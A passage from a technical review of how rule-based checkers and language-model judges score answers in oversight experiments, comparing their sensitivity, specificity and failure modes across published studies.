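*FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examines three such reports on FormalTCS, a benchmark of 143 theorems from theoretical computer science. In the first, the statement involved an average over a family of objects. The reference handled an empty family by relying on Lean's convention that division by zero gives zero, whereas the model's version treated the empty family as a separate case. A separate Lean proof showed that the two statements are equivalent by considering the empty and non-empty cases in turn, which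 the checker could not do. In the second, the reference and the model had each declared their own representation of a neural network, and the checker could not match the two. In the third, the reference was wrong because its definition of the lowest loss in a class of hypotheses let elements outside the class contribute a zero.

BEq+ can return "not proven" when comparing a reference with a copy that differs only in the name of one declared structure. When a general-purpose AI agent attempted all 143 translations, the checker marked 5 as equivalent and 137 as not proven, and the remaining file was broken. Counting everything except the 5 as wrong gives an accuracy of 3.5%. The three examples are too few to show how much higher the true figure is, but they show that "not proven" results include equivalent statements and faulty references, presumably alongside many real errors.

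### Testing checkers with rewrites that cannot change the meaning

Most answers in oversight experiments are far simpler than Lean statements, and checkers have more trouble with details such as full stops than with undecidability. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured such errors without human labels. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or an extra space, and gave the results to a checker as answers, so any rejection had to be a false mismatch. Other rewrites changed the meaning, for instance by making a number wrong by one, so any acceptance was a false match. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from mathematics datasets, and collected 307,420 verdicts.

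The verdicts came from four configurations. Two were settings of Math-Verify, one for LaTeX and one for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third was a string normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project, and the fourth was a three-stage reference implementation that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, then SymPy.

| Configuration | Accepted, covered forms only | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites |
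|---|---|---|
| **String normalizer** | 95.2% | about 87% |
| **Three-stage checker** | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| **Math-Verify, LaTeX** | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| **Math-Verify, plain expressions** | 53.8% | about 42% |

The first column gives Xin's headline result, a range from 53.8% to 95.2%. It excludes answer forms that, in Xin's judgment, a configuration does not claim to handle. This is fair to the software but too lenient for an experimenter, because an overseer whose correct answer is rejected loses the point whether or not the configuration claims to handle that form. The second column, calculated from Xin's counts, includes every meaning-preserving rewrite. The string normalizer leads in the first column but not in the second, because it rejects all rewritten sets and all unreduced fractions. Without the synthetic answers, the range in the first column narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%.

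The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Some disagreement is expected because the comparison includes forms outside the plain setting's scope. But Xin found that papers almost never state the configuration, and "we scored answers with Math-Verify" could describe either setting.

Trivial differences in spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's failures on covered forms and 74.1% of the plain setting's. Both settings rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a full stop followed it. Hugging Face says Math-Verify's normalization fixes spaces and dots, so these failures may happen before that step, at extraction. When "The answer is" came before a correct answer, the plain setting accepted only 28% of answers, the LaTeX setting 40% and the string normalizer 49%. People are likely to write sentences like that in a free-text box.

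The three-stage checker could not parse 12.7% of the meaning-preserving rewrites, but it accepted all the others. A grading script that catches these parsing errors and returns "incorrect" produces a false mismatch each time, so it's worth logging the errors separately.

This checker also had a 16.0% false-match rate on answers that were off by one. It accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more and rejected all 1,081 with a smaller reference, because its tolerance allows an error of 1 when 1 ≤ 10⁻⁴ × *r*, or *r* ≥ 10,000, where *r* is the reference. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer. Requiring exact equality for counts and other whole numbers would prevent these false matches, and the tolerance could be kept for measured or rounded quantities.

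None of the acceptance rates is an estimate of Se for a real experiment, because people do not produce these rewrites in these proportions. Estimating Se requires looking at answers that overseers or models actually wrote.

### How often rules reject correct answers in practice

Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two model responses to each problem. GPT-4o labelled each response as matching the reference or not. Two people checked 1,000 of the labels, some from a separate general-science dataset, and agreed with GPT-4o almost completely (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). The researchers then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong model.

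| Checker | Recall, four mathematics datasets | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|
| **VERL** | 0.78–0.92 | 0.35 |
| **Qwen-Math** | 0.86–0.95 | 0.58 |
| **Math-Verify** | 0.88–0.95 | 0.47 |

Recall is the share of matching answers that the checker accepted, and it equals Se when all the references are right and complete. Precision, the share of accepted answers that matched, was at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 in general science. The general-science questions cover subjects such as physics and finance, and their answers are more varied and less structured than those in mathematics. Two of the three checkers rejected more than half of the correct answers to the general-science questions.

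High precision does not guarantee high specificity. For example, a checker might have recall 0.88 and precision 0.99 on a set of 1,000 answers. If 800 of the answers match the reference, the checker accepts 704 of them and about 7 of the 200 that don't match, so its specificity is about 0.96. If only 200 match, it accepts 176 of them and about 2 of the other 800, so its specificity is above 0.99. Estimating specificity from a paper's precision figure therefore also requires the share of correct answers.

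Recall also fell as the answering models got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models solve, whose answers are more complex and so harder for rules to match. If the same holds for overseers, the checker will most often reject correct answers to the hardest questions, and so understate the benefit of a protocol that helps overseers answer them.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined responses that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. They had a model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times and kept the 226,000 rejected responses that contained a marked final answer. Two language models then judged each response against the reference, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual check of 200 of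 these found one mistake. The true number could be higher, because the manual check did not cover responses that only one of the models had accepted.

The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, not of all the model's responses as the paper's abstract says, so it doesn't estimate 1 − Se, the share of correct responses that the checker rejected. The published numbers allow a rough guess at 1 − Se. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make a million responses. If nearly all contained a marked final answer, the checker accepted about 774,000. If those were correct, it rejected 87,000 out of 861,000 correct responses, or about 10%. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for another rule-based checker, which produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on 500 MATH problems. It is therefore reasonable to expect an Se of about 0.9 from a well-configured mathematics checker, with lower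 values on harder datasets.

The causes of failure differ from those in Xin's experiment. Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences of notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Xin's rewrites mostly changed formulas, so ordinary language had little chance to cause failures there. Overseers' answers are probably more like the responses in *TinyV* than like Xin's rewrites.

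### Factual questions: what human graders found in 2023

The standard way to judge answers to factual questions was long to check whether they exactly matched an entry in a list of references. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, using 301 questions that people had originally asked a search engine. Twelve systems gave 1,490 distinct answers. Two annotators judged each answer using web search, without seeing which system had written it, and a third settled the 202 disagreements.

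The annotators accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half of these (50.3%) meant the same as a reference, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". A better judge could recover these false mismatches without any change to the references. Another 20.6% answered questions that have a list of correct answers, 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference, and about 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references. Many of the answers in these last three groups were rejected because of a problem with the reference or the matching rule.

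The errors fell unevenly on the twelve systems. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that tended to answer in full sentences when given no examples, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% with the human graders. R2-D2, a system that gave short answers drawn from retrieved passages, scored 52.8% by exact match and the same 71.4% with the human graders. Exact match therefore separated two equally accurate systems by 40 points because of their answer style. When InstructGPT first saw 64 example questions with short answers, it ranked eleventh by exact match but first with the human graders. Across all twelve systems, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order).

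In an oversight experiment, exact match would likewise penalize any protocol that leads overseers to write longer answers. The human-graded scores are also biased. Kamalloo and colleagues added the answers that annotators accepted to the original references and then rescored the systems, so an answer that matched a wrong reference still counted as correct.

An easy improvement is to write references as *regular expressions*, patterns that cover several wordings at once. On 444 older questions with such references, pattern matching ranked the systems in the same order as the human graders did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. It still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

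Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built EVOUNA, the collection in which Feng and colleagues later found many missing reference answers, in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. They used exact match only for a system that gives short answers. For the four language models, they accepted any answer that contained a reference answer. This rule works better than exact match on full-sentence answers, and the gaps between human and automatic scores were smaller. Human graders put accuracy 10 to 17 points above the automatic score on 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, and 7 to 8 points above it on 1,938 trivia questions.

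A containment check wrongly rejects "September 8, 2010" when the reference is "8 September 2010", and it wrongly accepts an answer that mentions the reference only to deny it. Wang and colleagues classified 100 errors by hand for each system and found both problems, though wrongly accepted answers were much rarer than wrongly rejected ones.

In the paper's main results, switching from automatic to human scoring swaps one neighbouring pair of systems on Natural Questions and leaves the order on the trivia questions unchanged. This is less than the significant divergence in rankings that the paper claims. A second table gives different human scores for the same systems, so even the single swap is uncertain. The evidence that rules can reorder systems comes mainly from Kamalloo and colleagues, and it is strongest for exact match applied to answers of very different lengths.

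### When rules are the best choice

Rules work best when the experimenter controls the form of the answer. Option letters, whole numbers and dates in a fixed format leave little room for extraction or parsing errors. Rules also return the same verdict every time, unlike the language-model graders Feng and colleagues used, and persuasive wording in an answer has no effect on them. When a rule makes a mistake, the experimenter can trace it to a particular step and fix it for every answer at once.

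Oversight experiments have an advantage over benchmarks here because the overseer is often a person who is still present when the script reads the answer. An entry form can have a separate field for the final answer, with the unit printed next to it. It can also show the overseer how the script read the entry ("You entered: 1/2") and ask for confirmation. This catches most extraction and parsing errors without revealing anything about the reference. In a verdict task, where the answers come from an AI, the prompt can ask for the final answer in a LaTeX box, as Hugging Face recommends.

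Before collecting data, the experimenter can test the checker on each reference followed by a full stop, inside a sentence, and in any other form overseers are likely to use. If the checker rejects many of these, changing a setting may be enough to fix this. The published report should give the checker's name, version and extraction settings, as Xin recommends, so that others can reproduce the scores.

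Huang and colleagues advise using rules alone only where both precision and recall are high. They judge that rules miss too many correct answers even on common mathematics datasets with short answers, and far more in general science. Rules with low recall are still useful as a first stage because nearly everything they accept is correct, so a language model or a person needs to check only the rejected answers.

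## Trained classifiers and language models as judges

One question in a reading test asks what types of teachers are retiring the most. The reference is "secondary school teachers", and a system answers "secondary school". A person can see that the answer is right, but exact match rejects it. A language model can also accept it, because it can read both the question and the answer. Language models' errors are harder to predict than a rule's, and depend on the model, the prompt and the answers being judged.

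### BEM, an early trained judge

In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) take the teachers example from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They trained a judge called BEM ("BERT matching") on human ratings of SQuAD answers. BERT is a small language model that researchers often adapt to classify text.

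The raters decided whether an answer could replace the reference. It had to keep all the relevant information in the reference and add nothing misleading or superfluous. Swapping the answer and the reference could therefore change the result. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" against the reference "HIV/AIDS". If the longer answer had been the reference, the shorter one would have failed because it left out a correct cause.

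Bulian and colleagues trained BEM on 9,090 answers that differed from the reference, and tried three sets of inputs. Given only the reference and the answer, BEM agreed with the raters on 89.3% of one system's answers. Adding the question raised this to 90.7%, and adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5%. The passage was needed in only 2 to 3% of cases and made the input much longer. The final version therefore takes the question, the reference and the answer, as most later judges do.

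On held-out SQuAD answers, BEM agreed with the raters 89.7% of the time, compared with 82.9% for word overlap with a tuned threshold. Two raters agreed with each other 92% of the time. On a harder dataset of search-engine questions, BEM agreed with a manual assessment on 87% of 300 answers.

BEM did much worse on ROPES, a set of questions about cause and effect. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, labelled 1,688 answers by hand and found that BEM disagreed with their labels on 702, or 42%. A plain word-overlap score with a threshold of 0.5 disagreed on only 51. BEM accepted "more" for "less", "Wednesday" for "Thursday" and "planet A" for "planet B". Li and colleagues were proposing a rival to BEM, but these verdicts are clearly wrong.

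This failure probably occurs because a wrong answer in ROPES is often the opposite of the right one but very close to it in topic. BEM was trained on SQuAD, where closeness to the reference is a better sign of a match. The failure matters for oversight experiments because the two sides in a debate often defend such opposite answers. An overseer who believes the wrong debater will write "less" when the reference is "more", and BEM could give that answer full credit.

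### What the judge sees

Most newer judges are either small models trained to compare answers with references or general-purpose language models prompted to give a verdict. CompassVerifier, an example of the first kind, comes in sizes from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Both kinds usually receive the question and the reference, along with either the whole response or only its final answer.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) shows the judge only the extracted final answer, while *U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024) shows it the full solution to a university mathematics problem. Many U-MATH problems contain several questions, and a solution counts as correct only if it answers all of them, so a single extracted expression would often not be enough. Showing the full solution also avoids the extraction errors that cause rule-based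 checks to reject correct answers.

The disadvantage is that the judge now reads an argument as well as an answer. One U-MATH problem gives the position of a particle over time and asks when it speeds up. The reference answer is (0, 1/2) and (2, ∞), because time cannot be negative. Suppose a solution gets every derivative and sign right but overlooks this condition and gives (−1, 1/2) and (2, ∞). A judge that sees only the answer will notice the wrong endpoint, but one that sees the full solution may accept the answer because the derivation is nearly perfect. A judge may also reject a correct answer because of a flawed step in the solution.

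Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, offer some indirect evidence. They gave small language models the question, the reference and a full response. The judges either looked only at the final answer and replied with one word, or reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. On mathematics, the one-word verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways. On commonsense questions, reasoning first was more accurate for 8 of 13, sometimes by a lot, with Qwen3-4B's accuracy rising from 71% to 95% on one dataset.

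The two conditions differ in both the instruction and the room to reason, so the experiment can't show which mattered. It scored the judge against a program that compares final answers, so a judge that rejected a right answer for bad reasoning counted as wrong. That standard suits experiments that measure whether overseers reach the right answer. In those experiments, showing the judge only the final answer is safest. If the judge has to find the answer in a longer text, the prompt should tell it to ignore the quality of the argument.

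### How much a reference helps

Chandak and colleagues ran the clearest comparison between judges with and without a reference. They measured agreement with *Scott's π*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of answers on which the two graders agree. P_e is the agreement expected by chance, calculated as *m*² + (1 − *m*)², where *m* is the average of the two graders' acceptance rates. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is −0.18.

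The first test used Qwen2.5-7B's free-form answers to the hardest problems in MATH and treated Math-Verify's decisions as the truth. With the reference, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, reached a π of 0.97, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98. Without the reference, DeepSeek-V3 reached only 0.72. Since about half of the answers were correct, these values correspond to raw agreement of roughly 98.5%, 99% and 86%. Scoring Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the problems gave a π of only 0.26, mostly because it picked the right option for problems it could not solve in free form.

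A judge with a reference answer only has to compare two expressions, which a small model can often do even for problems it could not solve. Without the reference, the judge would have to work out whether the answer is right, which can be almost as hard as solving the problem.

The values of 0.97 and 0.98 measure agreement with Math-Verify, which is rule-based, and rules reject some correct answers. That probably made little difference here. The models accepted about 52% of the answers. If Math-Verify had rejected one correct answer in ten, a perfect judge would have accepted about 58%, and its π with Math-Verify would have been about 0.88. So either Math-Verify made few mistakes on these answers or the models made the same ones. The first is likelier, which means that the answers were easy to compare and the test is weak evidence of how well the models judge harder ones.

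Chandak and colleagues graded ordinary-language answers by hand. They took questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options. Four models gave about 800 answers in total to each set. Two of the researchers independently graded every answer against the reference, using web search and a calculator. They allowed a 1% error on numbers, and when an answer and the reference differed in detail, they accepted the answer only if it included everything in the reference.

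The larger models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference did worse. The strongest of these were DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and in more than 80% of their errors they accepted an answer that the humans had marked wrong.

This is good evidence that a modern model with a reference can replace a human grader, but only for well-made questions. Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 of 800 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 of 198 from GPQA-Diamond. Se and Sp are probably lower without this filtering. The human graders worked from the reference, so the results measure agreement about matching and would not reveal a wrong reference.

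### Harder comparisons

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a wider range of answers. Its main set has 1,000 questions, whose answers are divided equally among numbers, expressions, multiple-choice selections and text. Each question comes with one correct and one incorrect response, labelled by at least two people. Because half the responses are correct, a judge's accuracy against these labels is the average of its Se and Sp, so J = 2 × accuracy − 1.

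Yan and colleagues also built a hard set by having five strong models judge a large pool of responses and selecting those on which the models split three to two. Human annotators labelled 291 responses in the set as correct and 709 as incorrect.

| Judge | Main set | Main set, no reference | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 95.9% | not tested | 87.9% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 95.8% | 78.9% | 71.8% |
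| **GPT-4o** | 93.2% | not tested | 72.6% |
| **CompassVerifier-32B** | 92.6% | not tested | 87.9% |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 92.0% | 74.4% | 72.4% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 83.3% | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | 81.1% | 62.1% | 51.5% |
| **Math-Verify** | 67.0% | not applicable | 76.0% |

Of the 12 models tested, 11 scored between 5.6 and 19.0 points lower without the reference. The twelfth scored below chance with or without it. Qwen3-32B's score dropped from 95.8% to 78.9%, which means that J fell from 0.92 to 0.58.

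Scores on the hard set are easy to misread because most of its responses are wrong. A judge that rejected every response would score 70.9%, barely below GPT-4o's 72.6%. Math-Verify beat GPT-4o on this set after losing to it by 26 points on the main one, and the likeliest reason is that its rules reject many responses. The way the set was selected also puts some judges at a disadvantage. It was defined by disagreements among five models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each response, at least two of the five had judged it wrongly, so their average accuracy could hardly exceed 60%.

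Even good judges made mistakes that a careful person would avoid. Models often rejected answers that listed several values in a different order from the reference. They also rejected unsimplified expressions that were equal to the reference. GPT-4o correctly judged 94.8% of numerical answers overall, but only 87.1% of those with several values and 78.1% of equations.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared two judges, Math-Verify and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, on complex mathematical answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. They wanted to decide which to trust for a new benchmark called PrincipiaBench. They sampled 200 answers on which the two disagreed, half accepted only by o3 and half only by Math-Verify. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers dropped those without a clear, shared label, which left 168.

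On these 168 answers, o3 was right 94% of the time and Math-Verify 6%. The two figures add up to 100% because the judges disagreed on every answer. The 6% therefore doesn't measure Math-Verify's overall accuracy, which would also count the many answers on which both judges were right.

Of the 75 answers that only o3 accepted, 70 matched the reference. Math-Verify had wrongly rejected these, as expected of a rule. For example, it rejected an infinite product because the answer called its index *m* and the reference called it *n*. More surprisingly, of the 93 answers that only Math-Verify accepted, 88 did not match, so a rule can also wrongly accept answers this complex. The sample can't be used to estimate how common such false matches are, because Aggarwal and colleagues took equal numbers from each side.

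### Whether models accept too much

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Their main figures for models come from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. According to the survey, a language model judging answers to 500 MATH problems accepted 33.6% of the incorrect ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, which gives an Se of 0.84, an Sp of 0.66 and a J of 0.50. The rule in the same study rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the incorrect ones, for a J of 0.90.

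Other results also suggest that judges err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. Most of the responses in the VerifyBench hard set are incorrect, so the judges that erred on them had mostly erred by accepting. This evidence is weakened by the possibility that the original pool already contained more incorrect responses than correct ones. Judges without a reference show the tendency most clearly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such a judge correctly rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models. Gupta and Joshi also report that some judges accept responses with no content.

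There are many exceptions, however. The table below gives Se and Sp for judges that had a reference, measured against human or partly human labels. The μ-MATH test, built by Chernyshev and colleagues, contains four models' solutions to each of 271 U-MATH problems that are hard to grade. The specificities for Principia follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Test | Se | Sp | J |
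|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o1** | μ-MATH | 91.4% | 88.6% | 0.80 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | μ-MATH | 77.3% | 92.2% | 0.70 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking** | μ-MATH | 89.2% | 70.8% | 0.60 |
| **GPT-4o** | μ-MATH | 70.1% | 85.9% | 0.56 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | μ-MATH | 62.5% | 89.5% | 0.52 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-72B** | μ-MATH | 80.9% | 66.8% | 0.48 |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | Principia | 92.0% | 97.8% | 0.90 |
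| **o3** | Principia | 93.3% | 94.6% | 0.88 |
| **CompassVerifier-3B** | Principia | 65.3% | 94.6% | 0.60 |

Only two of these nine judges clearly accept too many answers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and CompassVerifier-3B reject too many, and the other three are close to balanced. Gupta and Joshi cite another exception, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted 2.0% of incorrect answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. But the incorrect answers in that test were artificially corrupted and may have been unusually easy to reject.

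We can therefore reasonably expect a judge with no reference to accept too many answers. For a judge with a reference, we have to measure whether it accepts too many or too few. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Math-72B have almost the same J, but Claude would understate a group of overseers' accuracy if most of their answers were correct, while Qwen would overstate it if most were wrong.

A model's skill at mathematics does not reliably predict its skill at judging. Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 69% of the text-only U-MATH problems and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B solved 59%, yet the general model was the slightly better judge. The prompt can matter more. Replacing a general request to think step by step with explicit instructions on which steps to follow raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's macro-F1 from 69.8 to 81.5 but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 68.2 to 61.0.

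A judge's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. Chernyshev and colleagues found that judges generally did better on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B than on those by Qwen2.5-72B. For o1, macro-F1 was 94.4 on the Llama solutions and 86.1 on the Qwen solutions. One possible reason is that a small model's mistakes are more obvious. If a verdict task uses answers from two AI systems, the judge's labels could therefore be more reliable for one system than for the other, and a difference between overseers' results on the two might come partly from the judge.

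### Why the reported accuracies differ so much

The same kind of judge scores near 99% in one study and near 70% in another, partly because the comparisons differ in difficulty. Chandak and colleagues removed ambiguous questions, while Chernyshev and colleagues looked for problems that were hard to grade. The choice of responses also matters a lot, even when the judge and the kinds of question stay the same. Qwen3-32B scored 95.8% on one VerifyBench set and 71.8% on the other.

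A judge's accuracy also depends on the type of answer. On the main VerifyBench set, Math-Verify was right on 86% of numeric answers but only 52% of text answers, which is close to guessing. Language models' accuracy varies less between answer types, though almost all of them also do worse on text than on numbers.

Judges also differ greatly in strength, and size explains only part of the difference. With a reference, Qwen3-4B scored 92% on the main set and Llama-3.2-3B only 61%. Such differences may help explain why Cai and colleagues' judge did badly on MATH while Chandak and colleagues' judges did well. Gupta and Joshi describe Cai and colleagues' judge only as a language-model verifier, so it may have been a weak model or one without a reference. Training on comparisons can make up for small size. CompassVerifier-3B, which was trained this way, scored 90%, well above Llama-3.2-3B. But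 small general models have improved so much that this training now gives little advantage on ordinary answers.

The last cause is that accuracy depends on the share of correct answers in the test set, even if the judge's Se and Sp stay fixed. The following constructed example compares a lenient judge and a strict one that both have a J of 0.75.

| | 50% correct | 29.1% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
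| **Lenient judge (Se 0.95, Sp 0.80)** | 87.5% | 84.4% | 93.5% |
| **Strict judge (Se 0.80, Sp 0.95)** | 87.5% | 90.6% | 81.5% |

In the middle column, which has the same share of correct answers as the VerifyBench hard set, the strict judge scores six points higher than the lenient one. If 90% of the overseers' answers are correct, the lenient judge scores twelve points higher. CompassVerifier's high score on the hard set may partly reflect the advantage that set gives strict judges, since its smaller versions rejected many correct answers in the Principia test. An experimenter choosing a judge therefore needs its Se and Sp on answers similar to those the overseers will write, rather than its benchmark accuracy.

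### Consulting a model when the rule rejects

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reviews only the answers a rule rejects. Cai and colleagues use a small model in a similar way to estimate how often a rule rejects correct answers.

The combined judge accepts an answer if either the rule or the model would accept it. Let Se_r and Sp_r be the rates for the rule. Let *s* be the share of correct answers rejected by the rule that the model accepts, and *f* the share of incorrect answers rejected by the rule that the model accepts. Then

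Se = Se_r + (1 − Se_r) × *s*

Sp = Sp_r × (1 − *f*)

So the combination can't have a lower Se or a higher Sp than the rule alone. J improves when Se rises by more than Sp falls.

The next table shows the result for two models. The rates for the rule and the weak model come from Cai and colleagues, as reported by Gupta and Joshi. The strong model is hypothetical, with rates similar to those of the best judges above. The combined rows assume that the model's errors are independent of the rule's.

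| | Se | Sp | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule alone** | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| **Weak model alone** | 0.838 | 0.664 | 0.502 |
| **Rule, then weak model** | 0.983 | 0.664 | 0.647 |
| **Strong model alone** | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.920 |
| **Rule, then strong model** | 0.995 | 0.970 | 0.965 |

Adding the weak model makes the rule much worse. The model recovers most of the 10.4% of correct answers that the rule rejected, but it also accepts a third of the incorrect ones. Adding the strong model gives the best judge in the table. With this rule, the combination improves J only if *f* is less than 0.104 × *s*, so even a model that recovers every false mismatch must wrongly accept fewer than about one incorrect answer in ten. On general-science questions, where Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejects about half of the correct answers, a much weaker model would still help.

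The model will probably recover fewer correct answers than the table suggests. The answers a rule rejects are often in unusual forms, such as unsimplified expressions and reordered lists, and models have trouble with these too.

Published tests of two-stage judges mostly measure how much they help in training. Gupta and Joshi report that using TinyV to supply rewards during training improved the trained model's scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points, and that a combined judge tested by Huang and colleagues added 2.3 points. These gains don't show how a two-stage judge would affect an overseer's measured accuracy, and according to the survey, TinyV's rate of false matches is unreported.

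Like having experts review only the mismatches, this design leaves the rule's acceptances unchecked. That does little harm when answers are short numbers, but for the matrices and piecewise functions in the Principia test, it would have kept all 88 of the false matches that o3 caught. When answers are that complex, it is better to have a strong model check every answer and a person review every case where the model and the rule disagree. This adds little computation, since comparing an answer with a reference takes a model much less work than producing the answer did.

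## When the judge's own beliefs conflict with the reference

The judge, a language model that compares an overseer's answer with a reference, can often answer the question itself. Its own answer, or belief, sometimes differs from the reference, and it can then make two kinds of error.

For example, the correct answer to the HLE question about a nerve palsy is "midbrain", but the original reference was "reticular formation". A judge that followed this reference and rejected an overseer's answer of "midbrain" would be *anchoring*. If the reference were correct but the judge believed the answer was "reticular formation", it could reject "midbrain" or accept "reticular formation", *overriding* the reference.

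A judge that follows a wrong reference has still compared the two answers correctly, so the error is in the reference. A judge that overrides the reference with its own beliefs will accept some answers that differ from the reference (false matches) and reject some that agree with it (false mismatches).

### Following a wrong reference

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) measures anchoring by giving judges false solutions. Five models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks, most of them worth one or two marks. The models marked the answers with no solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. Three people also marked each answer, and their majority mark was the standard. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for example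 by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten.

The table gives the average difference between a model's mark and the human mark, as a percentage of the marks available.

| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
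| **GPT-5.2** | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| **Grok 4.1** | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |

Every model graded more accurately with a correct solution than with none, and far less accurately with a false one. With a false solution, errors rose most on correct answers. On the 652 answers that people gave full marks, errors were about 4 to 12% with a correct solution or none, and about 29 to 60% with a false one.

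Yeadon and colleagues describe five questions, each worth several marks, on which all five models gave zero to a fully correct response. Some were multi-step derivations with the working shown. Near-unanimous rejections were probably more common, because the models' average mark was often wrong by 80 to 100% of the marks available. An experimenter who looked for disagreement between judges would miss these errors.

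The models seem to have followed the false solution in some cases and overridden it in others. They gave correct answers roughly 40 to 71% of the marks when the solution was false, whereas a judge that always deferred to the solution would have given very few. Some of the alterations may have left part of a longer solution intact, and the prompt told the models to credit correct alternative methods. Even so, the paper's conclusion that models defer to the reference instead of evaluating the physics independently is too strong.

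A correct reference can also mislead a judge if it is only one of many acceptable answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had models look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judge the original article raised its precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A reference helped on questions with a single answer.

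### Overriding the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow a reference they believe is false. The study took about 3,450 questions from four general-knowledge and science datasets and paired each correct reference with a wrong replacement. Some replacements were random answers of the same type from the same dataset, and others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. The study kept only replacements that conflicted with the judges' beliefs.

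For each question, they also had GPT-4o write one answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. The judge saw all four combinations of reference and answer. It was supposed to accept only answers that agreed with the reference shown, whether or not that reference was true. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference had been changed from "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell". The judge rejected an answer naming Bing Russell because it relied on the correct answer, Shere Khan, instead of the reference.

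The thirteen judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. The table shows how often five of them followed randomly replaced references on NQ-Open, a set of search-engine questions.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference | Replaced, answer repeats it | Replaced, answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 96.5% | 59.3% | 26.8% | 91.7% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 97.6% | 64.2% | 54.3% | 74.1% |
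| **Qwen-2.5-72B** | 93.9% | 69.8% | 74.9% | 64.6% |
| **Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version** | 98.1% | 83.5% | 96.2% | 70.7% |
| **GPT-5** | 98.4% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 92.6% |

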